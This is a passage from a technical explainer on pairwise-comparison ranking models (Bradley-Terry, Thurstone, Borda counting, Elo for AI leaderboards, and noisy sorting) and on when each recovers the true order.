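Fitting Case V to the same three essays gives predictions of 67% for E over F and 80.5% for E over G, within about half a percentage point of the Bradley-Terry predictions. The scores are on a different scale, but the order and the relative gaps are the same.

Real data give similar results. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, fitted extended versions of both models to an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon on a seven-point preference scale. Both models fitted well and ranked the brands in the same order. The logistic scores were about 1.8 times as large, which is the ratio of the logistic curve's standard deviation to the normal curve's.

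The curves separate only when one item is far better than the other. In the table, one unit is the score gap that produces a 75% win rate under each model.

| Score gap | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 75% | 75% |
| 2 units | 90% | 91.1% |
| 3 units | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 units | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| 5 units | 99.6% | 99.96% |

At a gap of 4 units, 300 labels would contain about four upsets under Bradley-Terry and one under Thurstone, so telling the models apart takes many labels on lopsided pairs. Few people collect that many labels on pairs where the answer is obvious. In his 1928 study, Thurstone discarded every share above 97% or below 3% as unreliable, and those were the pairs on which the curves differ most. The difference can still matter when a labeller makes a mistake. At a gap of 5 units, an upset has a probability of about 1 in 240 under Bradley-Terry but 1 in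 2,700 under Thurstone, so one wrong click on such a pair shifts the Thurstone scores more.

### Ties

Both models originally required a winner. The simplest extension adds a threshold τ, and a labeller reports a tie when the two values differ by less than τ. If item i's score is higher by d, it wins with probability F(d − τ), and a tie has probability F(d + τ) − F(d − τ), where F is the link function. The Rao-Kupper model uses the logistic curve for F, and the Glenn-David model uses the normal curve. Davidson's model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

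Cattelan analyses a survey of 303 Vienna students who compared six universities as places to study abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. If each tie counts as half a win for each university, the Thurstone model gives London a 66% chance of being preferred to Paris. If the model instead includes a threshold that allows for ties, it gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for a tie. Both methods rank the six universities in the same order, though Cattelan notes that results can differ when ties are common.

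### What both models take for granted

Both models assume that one score is enough to describe each item, that the same curve converts the gap between two scores into a preference probability for every pair, and that a larger gap always means more agreement among the labels. They also assume that labels are independent once the scores are fixed.

In any model of this kind, if a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a must beat c at least as often as b beats d. Davidson and Marschak (1958) call this the quadruple condition in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. It holds because sₐ − s_b ≥ s_c − s_d can be rearranged as sₐ − s_c ≥ s_b − s_d.

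*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of an ordinary preference that breaks the rule. Four cars travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and their comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always choose the more economical car if it goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise judge by comfort. Car 1 beats car 2 in 75% of comparisons and car 3 beats car 4 in 62.5%, so under the rule car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4. But buyers judge cars 1 and 3 by comfort, and car 1 wins only 87.5% of the time, while they judge cars 2 and 4 by fuel economy, and car 2 always wins. No choice of curve can reproduce these numbers. The order of the cars is still clear, so breaking the rule distorts the scores but doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

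Labels are not independent when the same people label many pairs. Each of the 30 secretaries compared every pair of ribbons, so her tastes affected all ten of her answers. Agresti points out that the scores still approach the right values as data accumulate, if the model is otherwise correct, but the usual margins of error are invalid. In the extreme case, if 30 people with fixed opinions each label a pair ten times, their 300 labels contain no more information about the wider population than one label from each person would.

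### Do people's choices follow one curve?

Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker requirement than a fixed curve. It requires that if i ranks above j, then i does at least as well as j against every third item. So if i usually beats j and j usually beats k, then the rate at which i beats k is at least the larger of those two rates. Thurstone's Case V and Bradley-Terry both imply this, but so do many models with no fixed curve, including the model for the cars.

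The case for this weaker condition comes partly from gambling experiments. In *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, Wilcox and Ballinger (1997) tested several restrictions on how people choose between risky options. They rejected every parametric curve they tried, but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues cite this result and earlier experiments as grounds for assuming strong stochastic transitivity without a parametric curve.

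Other evidence is less favourable. *Extending the Bounds of Rationality* (Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers, 2006) reviews decades of experiments and concludes that people often violate strong stochastic transitivity. It reports violations in 25% of triples of monetary gambles, 26% of triples of gambles for cigarettes, and 46% of triples of celebrities people might like to talk to for an hour.

Those percentages overstate the problem, because chance alone can produce violations. Suppose the true win rates in a triple are 60%, 60% and 69%, which satisfy the condition. With 20 labels per pair, the observed rate for the 69% pair would fall below one of the other two about a third of the time. Violations that researchers could predict are better evidence. The table gives one example from Rieskamp and colleagues and two discussed in *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023).

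| Task | 1st beats 2nd | 2nd beats 3rd | 1st beats 3rd | Minimum for strong transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which rectangle is larger? | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Which lottery do you prefer? | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Which gamble do you prefer? | 59% | 72% | 51% | 72% |

In each case, one pair is easier to compare than the others because its members are alike. The first rectangle is slightly larger than the other two, which have equal areas, and people notice this more often when they compare it with the rectangle of similar shape. Similarly, suppose a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. Adding a bell makes the bicycle clearly better than the same bicycle without one, but the child still hesitates between it and the pony. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the child would have to choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony at least as reliably as over the plain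 bicycle.

The rectangle task has a right answer, so its violation comes from error, while the gambles concern preference. Error and variation in preference can therefore both break the condition. Rieskamp and colleagues cite an analysis that links violations to how comparable the options are, which may explain why experiments disagree. By the same reasoning, a single curve is unlikely to work well for a set of essays that mixes several drafts of one text with unrelated essays.

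He and Natenzon argue for a compromise called moderate transitivity, which in most cases requires only that the first item's win rate over the third exceed the smaller of the other two rates. Thurstone's full formula satisfies this condition because it divides the score gap by a quantity that can differ from pair to pair, so it can fit the rectangles and the lotteries, which Case V cannot. The gambles violate even the moderate condition, since 51% is below both 59% and 72%. However, the reviewers converted those figures into choice rates from ratings of how strongly people preferred each option.

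### When items differ in spread

Unequal spreads can also change the ranking. Suppose item X has a mean of 1.0 and a spread of 3, item Y has a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.5, and the other items have a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.5. Assuming no correlation, Thurstone's formula gives

- X beats an ordinary item with probability Φ(1.0 / √(3² + 0.5²)) = 63%
- Y beats an ordinary item with probability Φ(0.8 / √(0.5² + 0.5²)) = 87%
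- X beats Y with probability Φ(0.2 / √(3² + 0.5²)) = 53%

X has the highest mean and beats every other item by majority, so the Copeland rule puts it first. In a balanced design, Bradley-Terry puts Y first, because Y wins more comparisons overall. With just one ordinary item in the set, the fitted model predicts that Y beats X 57% of the time, but Y actually wins slightly less than half of their comparisons. Collecting more labels makes this prediction more precise but doesn't correct it.

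The choice of pairs can also change the ranking. If people compare X with Y more than about 4.6 times as often as they compare each of the other two pairs, the same model ranks X first. A misspecified model, meaning one that does not match the process that produced the labels, may therefore fail to correct for an uneven choice of pairs.

Whether it is a mistake to put Y first depends on why X has such a large spread, which the formula doesn't take into account. If X is a good essay in terrible handwriting, the spread is mostly error, and a ranking by quality should put X first. If X is a provocative essay that some readers love and others hate, the spread is disagreement. There is then a reasonable case for ranking Y higher, because a randomly chosen reader is much more likely to prefer Y to an ordinary essay than to prefer X to one.

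An experiment by Jerome Busemeyer, which Rieskamp and colleagues describe, shows a similar effect in real choices. People chose between a certain amount of money and one of two gambles. Both gambles paid nothing on average, but the low-risk one had a standard deviation of 5 cents and the high-risk one 50 cents. Against a certain loss of 1 cent, people took the low-risk gamble 75% of the time and the high-risk gamble 56% of the time. Against a certain gain of 1 cent, they took the low-risk gamble 30% of the time and the high-risk gamble 50%. To explain these results by scores alone, the low-risk gamble would need the higher score in the first case and the lower score in the second. A larger spread for the high-risk gamble explains both, because it pulls that gamble's win rates towards 50%.

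One remedy is to estimate a spread for each item, as Thurstone did in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli*, submitted in 1931. He asked 250 high-school students to compare 13 nationalities and ethnic groups. Allowing unequal spreads (Case III) reduced the average gap between predicted and observed shares from 3.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The worst fit under equal spreads, at 5.8 points, was again for Jews, the group with the largest estimated spread. Some improvement was likely anyway, because Case III fitted the same 78 pairs with 12 more free parameters. Thurstone also cautioned that the estimated spreads were only approximate.

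## When does counting wins rank as well as fitting a model?

In a balanced design, ranking items by their number of wins gives the same order as fitting a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood. This holds however the labels were produced, even if the labellers are careless, inconsistent or split into opposing camps. The two methods can disagree when some items face harder opponents than others, and then the fitted model usually ranks the items better.

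### Why the two orders agree

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose that each item has its own score, which can take any value, and that a researcher picks both items in each comparison at random from one common distribution. Let r(y) be the fitted score of item y and let σ be the logistic curve. At the best fit, no small change to any one score makes the labels more probable. For item y, this means

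average over opponents z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y beats z)] = 0

The average of P(y beats z) over opponents is y's Borda score, so

Borda(y) = average over opponents z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right side depends on y only through r(y), and every term in it rises with r(y). An item with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, and vice versa.

The proof holds for any win probabilities. Among the four responses about Schrödinger's cat, B beat A by 6 labels to 4, but A had 21 wins in total and B had 19. A Bradley-Terry fit to those 60 labels gives strengths of about 7 for A, 5.5 for B, 3.5 for C and 1 for D. It predicts that A beats B 56% of the time, although A won only 40% of the labels on that pair. The fit still ranks the four responses in the Borda order.

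The equation for the Borda score is older than the general result. It appears in Zermelo's chess paper, which *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) dates to 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Ford. According to Halpern and colleagues, they all assumed that the labels came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues came closest to the general form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for AI training. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves a version for actual vote counts. Counting wins and fitting the model give the same order if every pair receives the same number of votes, but may give different orders otherwise.

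The result also depends on the logistic curve. Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1963 argument by Bühlmann and Huber that Bradley-Terry is the only model in which the win totals contain all the information in the labels about the scores. If three labels form a ring, in which k beats l, l beats m and m beats k, reversing all three leaves the totals unchanged, because each item still has one win from the ring. If only totals matter, the ring and its reverse must be equally probable. The odds that k beats m must then equal the odds that k beats l times the odds that l beats m, and this rule leads to Bradley-Terry.

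Thurstone's model can therefore rank items differently from their win totals even in a balanced design. Suppose people label each pair of three items 200 times. A beats B 105–95, A beats C 190–10, and B beats C 198–2. A has 295 wins and B has 293, so counting and Bradley-Terry both put A first. Thurstone's Case V puts B first because it gives more weight to losses against a much weaker item, and A lost to C ten times while B lost to C only twice.

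Developers often replace all the labels on a pair with the majority label before fitting a reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fit then follows the Copeland rule instead of the Borda rule, so B would rank first among the four responses.

### When items face different opponents

Suppose X has a true score of 2 and meets only a strong opponent with a score of 2.5, while Y has a true score of 0 and meets only a weak opponent with a score of −1. Under Bradley-Terry, X wins σ(−0.5) = 38% of its comparisons and Y wins σ(1) = 73%. Ranking by win rate puts Y first, although X would win 88% of comparisons with Y.

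A Bradley-Terry fit cannot rank X against Y from these labels alone, because no comparison connects the two pairs. Comparisons between the two opponents would connect them. The strong opponent beats the weak one 97% of the time, which puts them 3.5 points apart. X is 0.5 below the strong opponent and Y is 1 above the weak one, so the fit correctly places X 3.5 − 0.5 − 1 = 2 points above Y. But the estimate depends heavily on the comparisons between the opponents. If 100 of those labels split 94–6 instead of 97–3, the estimated gap between X and Y would fall to about 1.25.

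It also relies on the assumed curve. Under strong stochastic transitivity alone, the same win rates are compatible with Y ranking above X. For example, the strong opponent might beat Y 55% of the time, Y might beat X 55% of the time, and X might beat the weak opponent 70% of the time. More labels on the original three pairs would never rule this out. Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*. If a chain of comparisons connects all the items, unlimited labels determine every score in a parametric model with a known curve, but under strong stochastic transitivity, many common designs leave some win probabilities unknown however many labels people provide. Assigning items to places in the design at random largely solves the problem, because it makes a damaging arrangement unlikely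 when there are many items.

When a model assumes the wrong curve, fitting it may correct only part of the distortion. With 30 labels each on A–B and C–D and ten on every other pair, share of wins ranked the four responses C, B, A, D. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same expected labels gives B, A, C, D. It moves C to third because it allows for C's many comparisons against D, but it puts B above A, while the balanced design puts A first. No set of Bradley-Terry strengths can match all six win rates, so the heavily labelled pairs have more influence on the fit.

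Tennis is a real example of uneven opponents. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, ranked 875 male professionals from their matches between 2000 and 2018. Only 7.13% of the possible pairs played each other, and who met whom depended on how good the players were. Counting wins put David Ferrer fourth, ahead of Andy Murray, while Bradley-Terry gave the more familiar order of Djokovic, Federer, Nadal and Murray. No true ranking of the players is known, so this comparison relies on their reputations.

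### How many labels counting needs

Under strong stochastic transitivity, a higher-ranked item does at least as well against every opponent as a lower-ranked one, so its Borda score is at least as high. Counting wins therefore recovers the true order under Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's Case V and many models with no fixed curve, provided that opponents are balanced, there are enough labels and no two Borda scores are tied.

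Shah and Wainwright calculate how many labels are enough. There are n items, and each pair has r opportunities for a comparison, each of which takes place with probability p. An item therefore takes part in roughly npr comparisons. Let Δ be the difference in Borda score between the item in place k and the next one down. If

Δ ≥ 8 √(log n / npr)

then the k items with the most wins are the true top k, except with probability at most 1/n¹⁴. This needs no assumption about the win probabilities, not even transitivity, because the "true" top k means the k items with the highest Borda scores. Halving the gap quadruples the number of labels required.

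They also prove that if the 8 in the formula becomes 1/7, any method will fail at least one time in seven for some set of win probabilities, even if the labels follow Bradley-Terry and the researcher knows this. In the worst case, then, knowing the right model reduces the required labels by at most a constant factor. These results allow that factor to be as large as about 3,100, because the two constants differ by a factor of 56 and the number of labels depends on the square of the constant. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting*, reduce the 8 to about 4 when every planned comparison takes place.

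These guarantees are more useful for showing how the required number of labels grows than for estimating how many a real project needs. With 100 items and ten labels per pair (49,500 labels), the bound from Chen and colleagues guarantees the correct top ten with 95% probability only if the tenth and eleventh items differ by about 10 percentage points in Borda score. Adjacent items in a list of 100 differ by at most about one point on average. Counting will often do better than its worst-case guarantee, and small mistakes may not matter. Shah and Wainwright show that if up to two of the ten chosen items are allowed to be wrong, the relevant gap is the larger one between the eighth and thirteenth items.

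### Is counting more robust than a fitted model?

Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with a method called Spectral MLE in simulations with 500 items. They simulated labels for every pair and tested how well each method found the top 125 items, running 50 trials for each way of producing the labels.

| How the labels arose | Counting | Spectral MLE |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Always correct | Always correct |
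| Thurstone | Always correct | Always correct |
| Bradley-Terry, except for one item that beats the first quarter of the items and loses to the rest | Always correct | Failed |
| A process with strong stochastic transitivity but no fixed curve | Always correct | Often failed |
| Two groups of people with opposite orders | Always correct | Often failed |
| Bradley-Terry with far fewer labels than the guarantee needs | Fewer errors | More errors |

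These results are weak evidence against Bradley-Terry because Spectral MLE is not a full maximum-likelihood fit. A full Bradley-Terry fit would have produced the same order as counting in all six rows, since every pair had the same number of labels. The test also favoured counting because the correct answer was defined as the Borda order and, in the first five rows, Shah and Wainwright chose the number of labels to suit their guarantee.

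Spectral methods rank items by an imaginary random walk, which moves from an item to one that beats it, with a probability proportional to how often it does so. Items where the walk spends more time rank higher. If the labels follow Bradley-Terry, the share of time at each item is proportional to its strength. In general, the shares satisfy

share(i) = Σⱼ share(j) P(i beats j) / Σⱼ P(j beats i)

so a win over a highly ranked item counts for more than a win over a weak one. Spectral MLE starts from an estimate of this kind and then adjusts the scores one at a time.

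This weighting can reverse the Borda order. Suppose that with 100 labels per pair, B beats A 55–45, A beats C 95–5, and B beats C 80–20. A has 140 wins, B has 135 and C has 25, so counting and a full Bradley-Terry fit both put A first. The random walk spends about 3% more time at B than at A, because B's wins over A count for much more than A's wins over C. Putting B first is not obviously a mistake, since B wins a majority of labels against both A and C.

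In *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, Makur and Singh (2024) prove that a small departure from the model can be enough for such a reversal. They construct sets of win probabilities in which one item has the higher Borda score and another has the higher spectral score. As the number of items n grows, the departure from Bradley-Terry shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the gap between the reversed items' Borda scores is roughly 1/n. Their result is consistent with the proof that Bradley-Terry and Borda agree, because that proof concerns the maximum-likelihood fit, while their "BTL ranking" (for Bradley-Terry-Luce) is the spectral order.

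Real data with an independent answer key are more informative. Shah and Wainwright used three of the Mechanical Turk tasks with known answers. Counting recovered the top quarter of the items more accurately than Spectral MLE, but the tasks had only 16, 10 and 8 items. Chen and colleagues compared counting with a spectral method on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Counting did better there too, but the study used the Borda order of the full dataset as the correct answer.

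Zhang and Chen compared counting wins with a full maximum-likelihood fit. Their simulations used 100 items and 10,000 labels on randomly chosen pairs, with some pairs slightly more likely to be chosen than others. The table shows the percentage of pairs each method put in the wrong order. The last column is for their own method, which searches for the order that agrees with the most labels.

| How the labels arose | Counting | Bradley-Terry | Most agreement |
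|---|---|---|---|
| Each label has its own chance of being right, from 55% to 95% | 8.94% | 6.37% | 2.25% |
| Labels are right about 80% of the time within each half of the list and 70% between halves | 12.52% | 8.65% | 1.66% |
| Bradley-Terry | 7.10% | 3.76% | 6.48% |

Bradley-Terry beat counting in every row, and also with 200 and 500 items, even though the labels in the first two rows don't follow its curve. The uneven design is a likely reason. With about two labels per pair, roughly one pair in seven gets none by chance, so items differ in how many opponents they have and how strong those opponents are. Bradley-Terry adjusts for both. Chen and colleagues saw a similar weakness in counting in simulations where many planned comparisons did not take place, and reduced it by dividing each item's wins by the number of comparisons.

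This comparison also depends on which order counts as correct. Zhang and Chen use the order that agrees with the majority on every pair, which suits a method that maximises agreement. In the second row, the Borda order would differ from the majority order on 2.7% of pairs even with unlimited labels. Most of the errors for counting and Bradley-Terry in that row must therefore come from having too few labels, but some come from estimating a different order.

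Counting did far worse when similar items were mostly compared with each other. In a second set of simulations, people ranked three to five items at a time, and about four times in five all the items came from the same half of the list. Counting put 32% to 37% of pairs in the wrong order, where a random order would get 50% wrong. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings of several items, got between 1% and 20% wrong.

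### Choosing the next pair from earlier labels

A researcher can use fewer labels by choosing new pairs based on earlier results. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) presents a counting method that does this. In each round, the method compares every item whose place is still uncertain with an opponent chosen at random from all the other items. It records the item's win rate with a margin of error, and stops testing the item once its place is clear. Because the opponents are random, the win rate remains a fair estimate of the Borda score even though some items receive many more labels than others.

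If neighbouring items differ by about 1/n in Borda score, a fixed random design needs on the order of n³ labels to find the top items, while the adaptive method needs about n², ignoring logarithmic factors. The adaptive method soon drops items far from the boundary, so most of the labels go to the difficult items near it.

Assuming Bradley-Terry or another known curve adds little to this saving. Heckel and colleagues prove that the assumption reduces the number of labels needed by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as all win probabilities stay well away from 0 and 1. Any achievable set of Borda scores can also arise under a parametric model, so assuming one does not rule out the difficult cases.

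The exception is when the better item almost always wins. Ranking then resembles ordinary sorting, where if a beats b and b beats c, there is no need to compare a with c. A method that uses this can find the best of n items with about n log n comparisons, while counting needs about n² log n. Essays of similar quality are far from this case, but a mix of excellent and unreadable ones might be close to it.

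In simulations by Heckel and colleagues with ten items, the counting method needed fewer comparisons to find the best item than two methods built for more structured data, except when the largest win probability was very close to 1. When the researchers replaced some of the Bradley-Terry win probabilities with random numbers, the counting method kept finding the item with the highest Borda score, but the other two failed much more often, even after small changes. A maximum-likelihood fit might not fail in the same way, because both of those methods are adaptive procedures with their own rules for choosing and eliminating items.

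### Ranking AI models

Chatbot Arena is a website where people vote on which of two AI models gave the better answer. It first used Elo ratings and later switched to Bradley-Terry scores, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes. The models face different opponents, so their average win rates, though simpler to compute, aren't directly comparable.

Elo, which comes from chess, uses the same logistic curve but updates the ratings after every vote. The winner gains K × (1 − its predicted chance of winning), where K is a fixed step size, and the loser drops by the same amount. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start at 1,000 with K = 32, and each beats the other once. The first winner rises to 1,016 and the other falls to 984. The second vote moves 17.5 points the other way, because the lower-rated model was slightly less likely to win. The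 more recent winner finishes about 3 points ahead, whereas a Bradley-Terry fit to both votes would give the models equal scores.

*Inclusion Arena* (2025), a paper on another platform for rating AI models, lists this dependence on order as a drawback of Elo. *am-ELO* (2025) attributes Elo's instability when rating AI models to its origin in competitive games. Giving recent results extra weight makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but not for an AI model that stays the same.

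Elo can predict well even when the data do not follow Bradley-Terry. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) reports that Elo-like methods outperformed more complex rating systems on some such datasets, and that the results depended heavily on how sparse the data were. A more flexible system can eventually fit better but needs more data, so a simple system may do better when data are scarce, even if it assumes the wrong curve for win probabilities. The same study found that Elo can fail to give a consistent order even when the data contain no cycles.

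Bradley-Terry predictions also depend on how ties are handled. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested a version that updates after each vote and normally moves two models' ratings closer together after a tie. Ignoring ties in these updates improved its predictions by about 1% on average, while leaving out randomly chosen votes instead made almost no difference.

Some evaluations save effort by comparing every AI model with one fixed opponent, called an anchor. The other models all face the same opponent, so counting wins and fitting Bradley-Terry must rank them in the same order. That ranking can still differ from the one based on comparing all pairs. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), which used an AI judge, the rankings from nine anchors differed from the all-pairs ranking on about 2% to 4% of pairs.

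The study also found that these orders disagreed with Chatbot Arena's human ranking on 24% to 29% of pairs. For these anchors, using a single opponent changed the ranking much less than replacing human voters and their prompts with an AI judge and a fixed test did.

### Learning the curve from the data

A middle course is to keep one score per item but estimate the link function instead of choosing it in advance. In *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, Yamasaki (2026) starts with an ordinary logistic fit, then holds the scores fixed and finds the curve that best matches the observed win rates, requiring only that a larger score gap never lowers the win probability. The method then refits the scores to the new curve, and can repeat the curve and score fits.

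To fit the curve, an algorithm merges neighbouring results that are in the wrong order. Suppose score gaps of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 have observed win rates of 60%, 75% and 65%. The win rate falls between the last two, so the algorithm replaces both with their average of 70%. This can leave flat stretches in the curve, including one at 50%, where the model predicts an even split between items with different scores. Yamasaki therefore ranks items by their Borda scores under the fitted curve, not by the scores themselves.

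Yamasaki tested the method on simulated players whose win probabilities followed a curve with much heavier tails than the logistic one, so upsets were common even between very unequal players. The method ranked held-out pairs better than ordinary Bradley-Terry in most simulated settings and in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results from recent seasons. Too many rounds of refitting made it worse because the fitted curve began to follow chance variation, so Yamasaki chose the number of rounds by testing on data left out of the fit.

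The model predicts more exact ties than ordinary Bradley-Terry, and Yamasaki suggests that part of the improvement in its ranking score comes from leaving difficult pairs tied. Ties are useful if a leaderboard can show them, but less so if someone has to choose between two items. None of the tests used human preference labels. The method still assumes that one curve applies to every pair, so it could not reproduce the choices of the car buyers who switch between comfort and fuel economy.

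## What does noisy sorting assume, and do human labellers fit it?

Noisy sorting is the task of recovering an order when some of the comparisons are wrong. Computer scientists usually study it with a model that has no scores. The items have one true order, and each label agrees with it with probability 1/2 + g, where g is a fixed number between 0 and 1/2. With g = 0.3, labels are right 80% of the time. The distance between items in the order makes no difference, so labellers are as likely to get the best and worst essays the wrong way round as the best and second best. In a looser version, each label is right with probability at least 1/2 + g, so some pairs can be easier than others.

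### The most likely order

Suppose there are m labels, each wrong with probability e = 1/2 − g, independently of the others. If an order contradicts d of the labels, the probability of getting exactly those labels when that order is true is

(1 − e)^(m − d) × e^d

Each further label that an order contradicts multiplies the probability of the labels by e/(1 − e), which is less than one. The most likely order is therefore the one that contradicts the fewest labels, and choosing it is called Kemeny's rule. Among the four responses about Schrödinger's cat, the order B, A, C, D contradicts 15 of the 60 labels, while the Borda order A, B, C, D contradicts 17. If labels are wrong 25% of the time, the 60 labels are 3² = 9 times as probable under B, A, C, D as under the Borda order.

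The idea goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 treated votes as fallible judgements about which option is best. He showed that if the majority preferences fit a single order, that order is the most probable one. Majorities can also form a cycle, but according to *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, his method for breaking cycles gives consistent results only for three options. Young (1988) showed in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* that Kemeny's rule gives the most probable order for any number of options.

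For example, suppose A beats B by 8 labels to 2, B beats C by 7 to 3, and C beats A by 6 to 4. The order A, B, C agrees with 8 + 7 + 4 = 19 labels, more than any other order, so it is the ranking under Kemeny's rule, even though it contradicts the narrowest majority, C over A. Finding the best order becomes difficult with more items. Twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and no known method quickly finds the best one for every possible set of labels.

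### Why Bradley-Terry and Thurstone cannot represent this model

In noisy sorting, the first of three ranked items beats the second and the third equally often. In a model that gives the items different scores and uses a strictly increasing link function, such as the logistic or normal curve, the first item beats the third more often than it beats the second, because the score gap is larger. For example, if the higher-ranked item wins 80% of the time in every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit to the three items predicts 73% for neighbours and 87% for the first against the third.

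Pananjady and colleagues state more broadly that no smooth curve can represent noisy sorting, except when there are no errors. Strictly, a smooth curve that levels off at 80% could, if all the scores were far enough apart to reach the flat part. The scores would then only give the order of the items.

Because noisy sorting has no scores, it also matters more which pairs are labelled. Two neighbours in the true order have the same chance of beating any third item, so only labels on the pair itself can show which is better.

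### If asking again gives a fresh answer

In one version of the problem, a researcher can ask about the same pair repeatedly, and each answer has a new, independent chance of being wrong. Enough labels will then recover the exact order with near certainty. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, found how many labels this takes for a long list when the researcher chooses each pair in light of earlier answers:

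[1/I + 1/((1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e))] × n log₂ n

Here I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e) is the information in one label, in bits. The first term is the number of labels needed to learn roughly where everything belongs, because specifying an order takes about n log₂ n bits. The second is the number needed to make sure that every item is on the right side of its neighbours.

At 20% error, a label carries only 0.28 bits. The two terms are 3.60 and 0.83, so 20 items need about 4.43 × 86.4 = 383 labels. That averages about two labels for each of the 190 pairs, but an efficient method would spread them very unevenly. The figure is only a rough guide for such a short list. For example, specifying an order of 20 items takes 61 bits, but the formula uses 86.

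Researchers can save labels by no longer asking about a pair once the answer is clear. If 20% of labels are wrong, a researcher who stops when one item leads by five answers will need 8.3 labels on average and will choose the wrong item about 0.1% of the time. A majority vote with a fixed number of labels needs 21 for the same reliability. An efficient sorting method makes at most 62 comparisons for 20 items, so the total would be about 520 labels with early stopping and 1,300 with fixed majority votes. In both cases the chance of any mistake is at most about 6%.

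Repeating each comparison a fixed number of times, however large, eventually fails as lists get longer, because the majority will be wrong on some pair. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (Wang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2022) proves this for merge sort, a standard sorting method.

### If each pair has one fixed answer

In the other version, the extreme case mentioned earlier, each pair has one fixed answer, and no method can reliably recover the exact order. For example, twenty items contain ten separate pairs of neighbours (first and second, third and fourth, and so on), and only one label helps to order each pair. Even someone who knew the rest of the order would have a 0.8 chance of getting each pair right, and would get all ten right only 0.8¹⁰ = 11% of the time.

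Braverman and Mossel (2008), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, prove, however, that with high probability Kemeny's rule puts every item within order log n places of its true position. The total displacement is of order n, so the average displacement doesn't grow with the length of the list. Geissmann and colleagues prove that no method can improve on these growth rates. Large displacements are rare because an item moves too far only if roughly half of its labels against the items it passes are wrong. At 20% error, the chance that at least half are wrong is about 3% for ten labels and 0.3% for twenty.

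At a 20% error rate, the constant multiplying log n in Braverman and Mossel's proof is over two million, so the theorem gives no useful limit on mistakes in a list of 20 items.

Their algorithm adds items to the list one at a time. It compares each new item with blocks of consecutive items and uses the majority result in each block to find roughly where the item belongs. It then looks for the best order of the enlarged list. Because no item should need to move far, the algorithm can split the list in half, consider only the few ways items near the middle might change sides, and repeat this within each half. It stores the best order for each small group so it never solves the same group twice.

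This is much faster than trying every order but still impractical. According to Geissmann and colleagues, the running time is n raised to a power of roughly 110,525/(1 − 2e)⁴, and that power is over 850,000 at 20% error. Their own algorithm, RiffleSort, takes time proportional to n log n and matches the best possible growth rates, though it doesn't necessarily find Kemeny's order. Its guarantee requires an error rate below 25% if the rate is the same for every pair. If the rate varies and some pairs may be free of error, the rate must be below 1/11 (about 9%) on every pair. The three Mechanical Turk tasks described earlier had average error rates of 17% to 40%, so the guarantee for varying rates would not cover them.

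Ordinary sorting methods use few labels but magnify mistakes. Quicksort picks an item at random, divides the others into better and worse, and repeats the process within each group. One wrong label can put an item in the wrong group for good. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates that when errors are rare, the expected number of pairs in the wrong order is about

e × [n² + 3n − 2(n + 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n)]

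With 20 items and a 1% error rate, quicksort misorders 3.1 pairs on average. Labelling all 190 pairs would produce an average of 1.9 wrong labels, before any correction. Quicksort makes more mistakes because it uses only about 71 labels.

### How accuracy depends on the number of labels

Mao, Weed and Rigollet (2017), in *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting*, studied N labels on randomly chosen pairs. They showed that the best possible method leaves, in the worst case, a number of misordered pairs proportional to

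n³ / (N g²)

up to the point where the labels are too few to be of any use. If each pair instead has a probability q of receiving a single label, the number is proportional to n/(q g²), which is the same rate when the expected number of labels is the same. Doubling the labels halves the number of misordered pairs. Raising the error rate from 20% to 40% cuts g from 0.3 to 0.1, so the same accuracy takes nine times as many labels.

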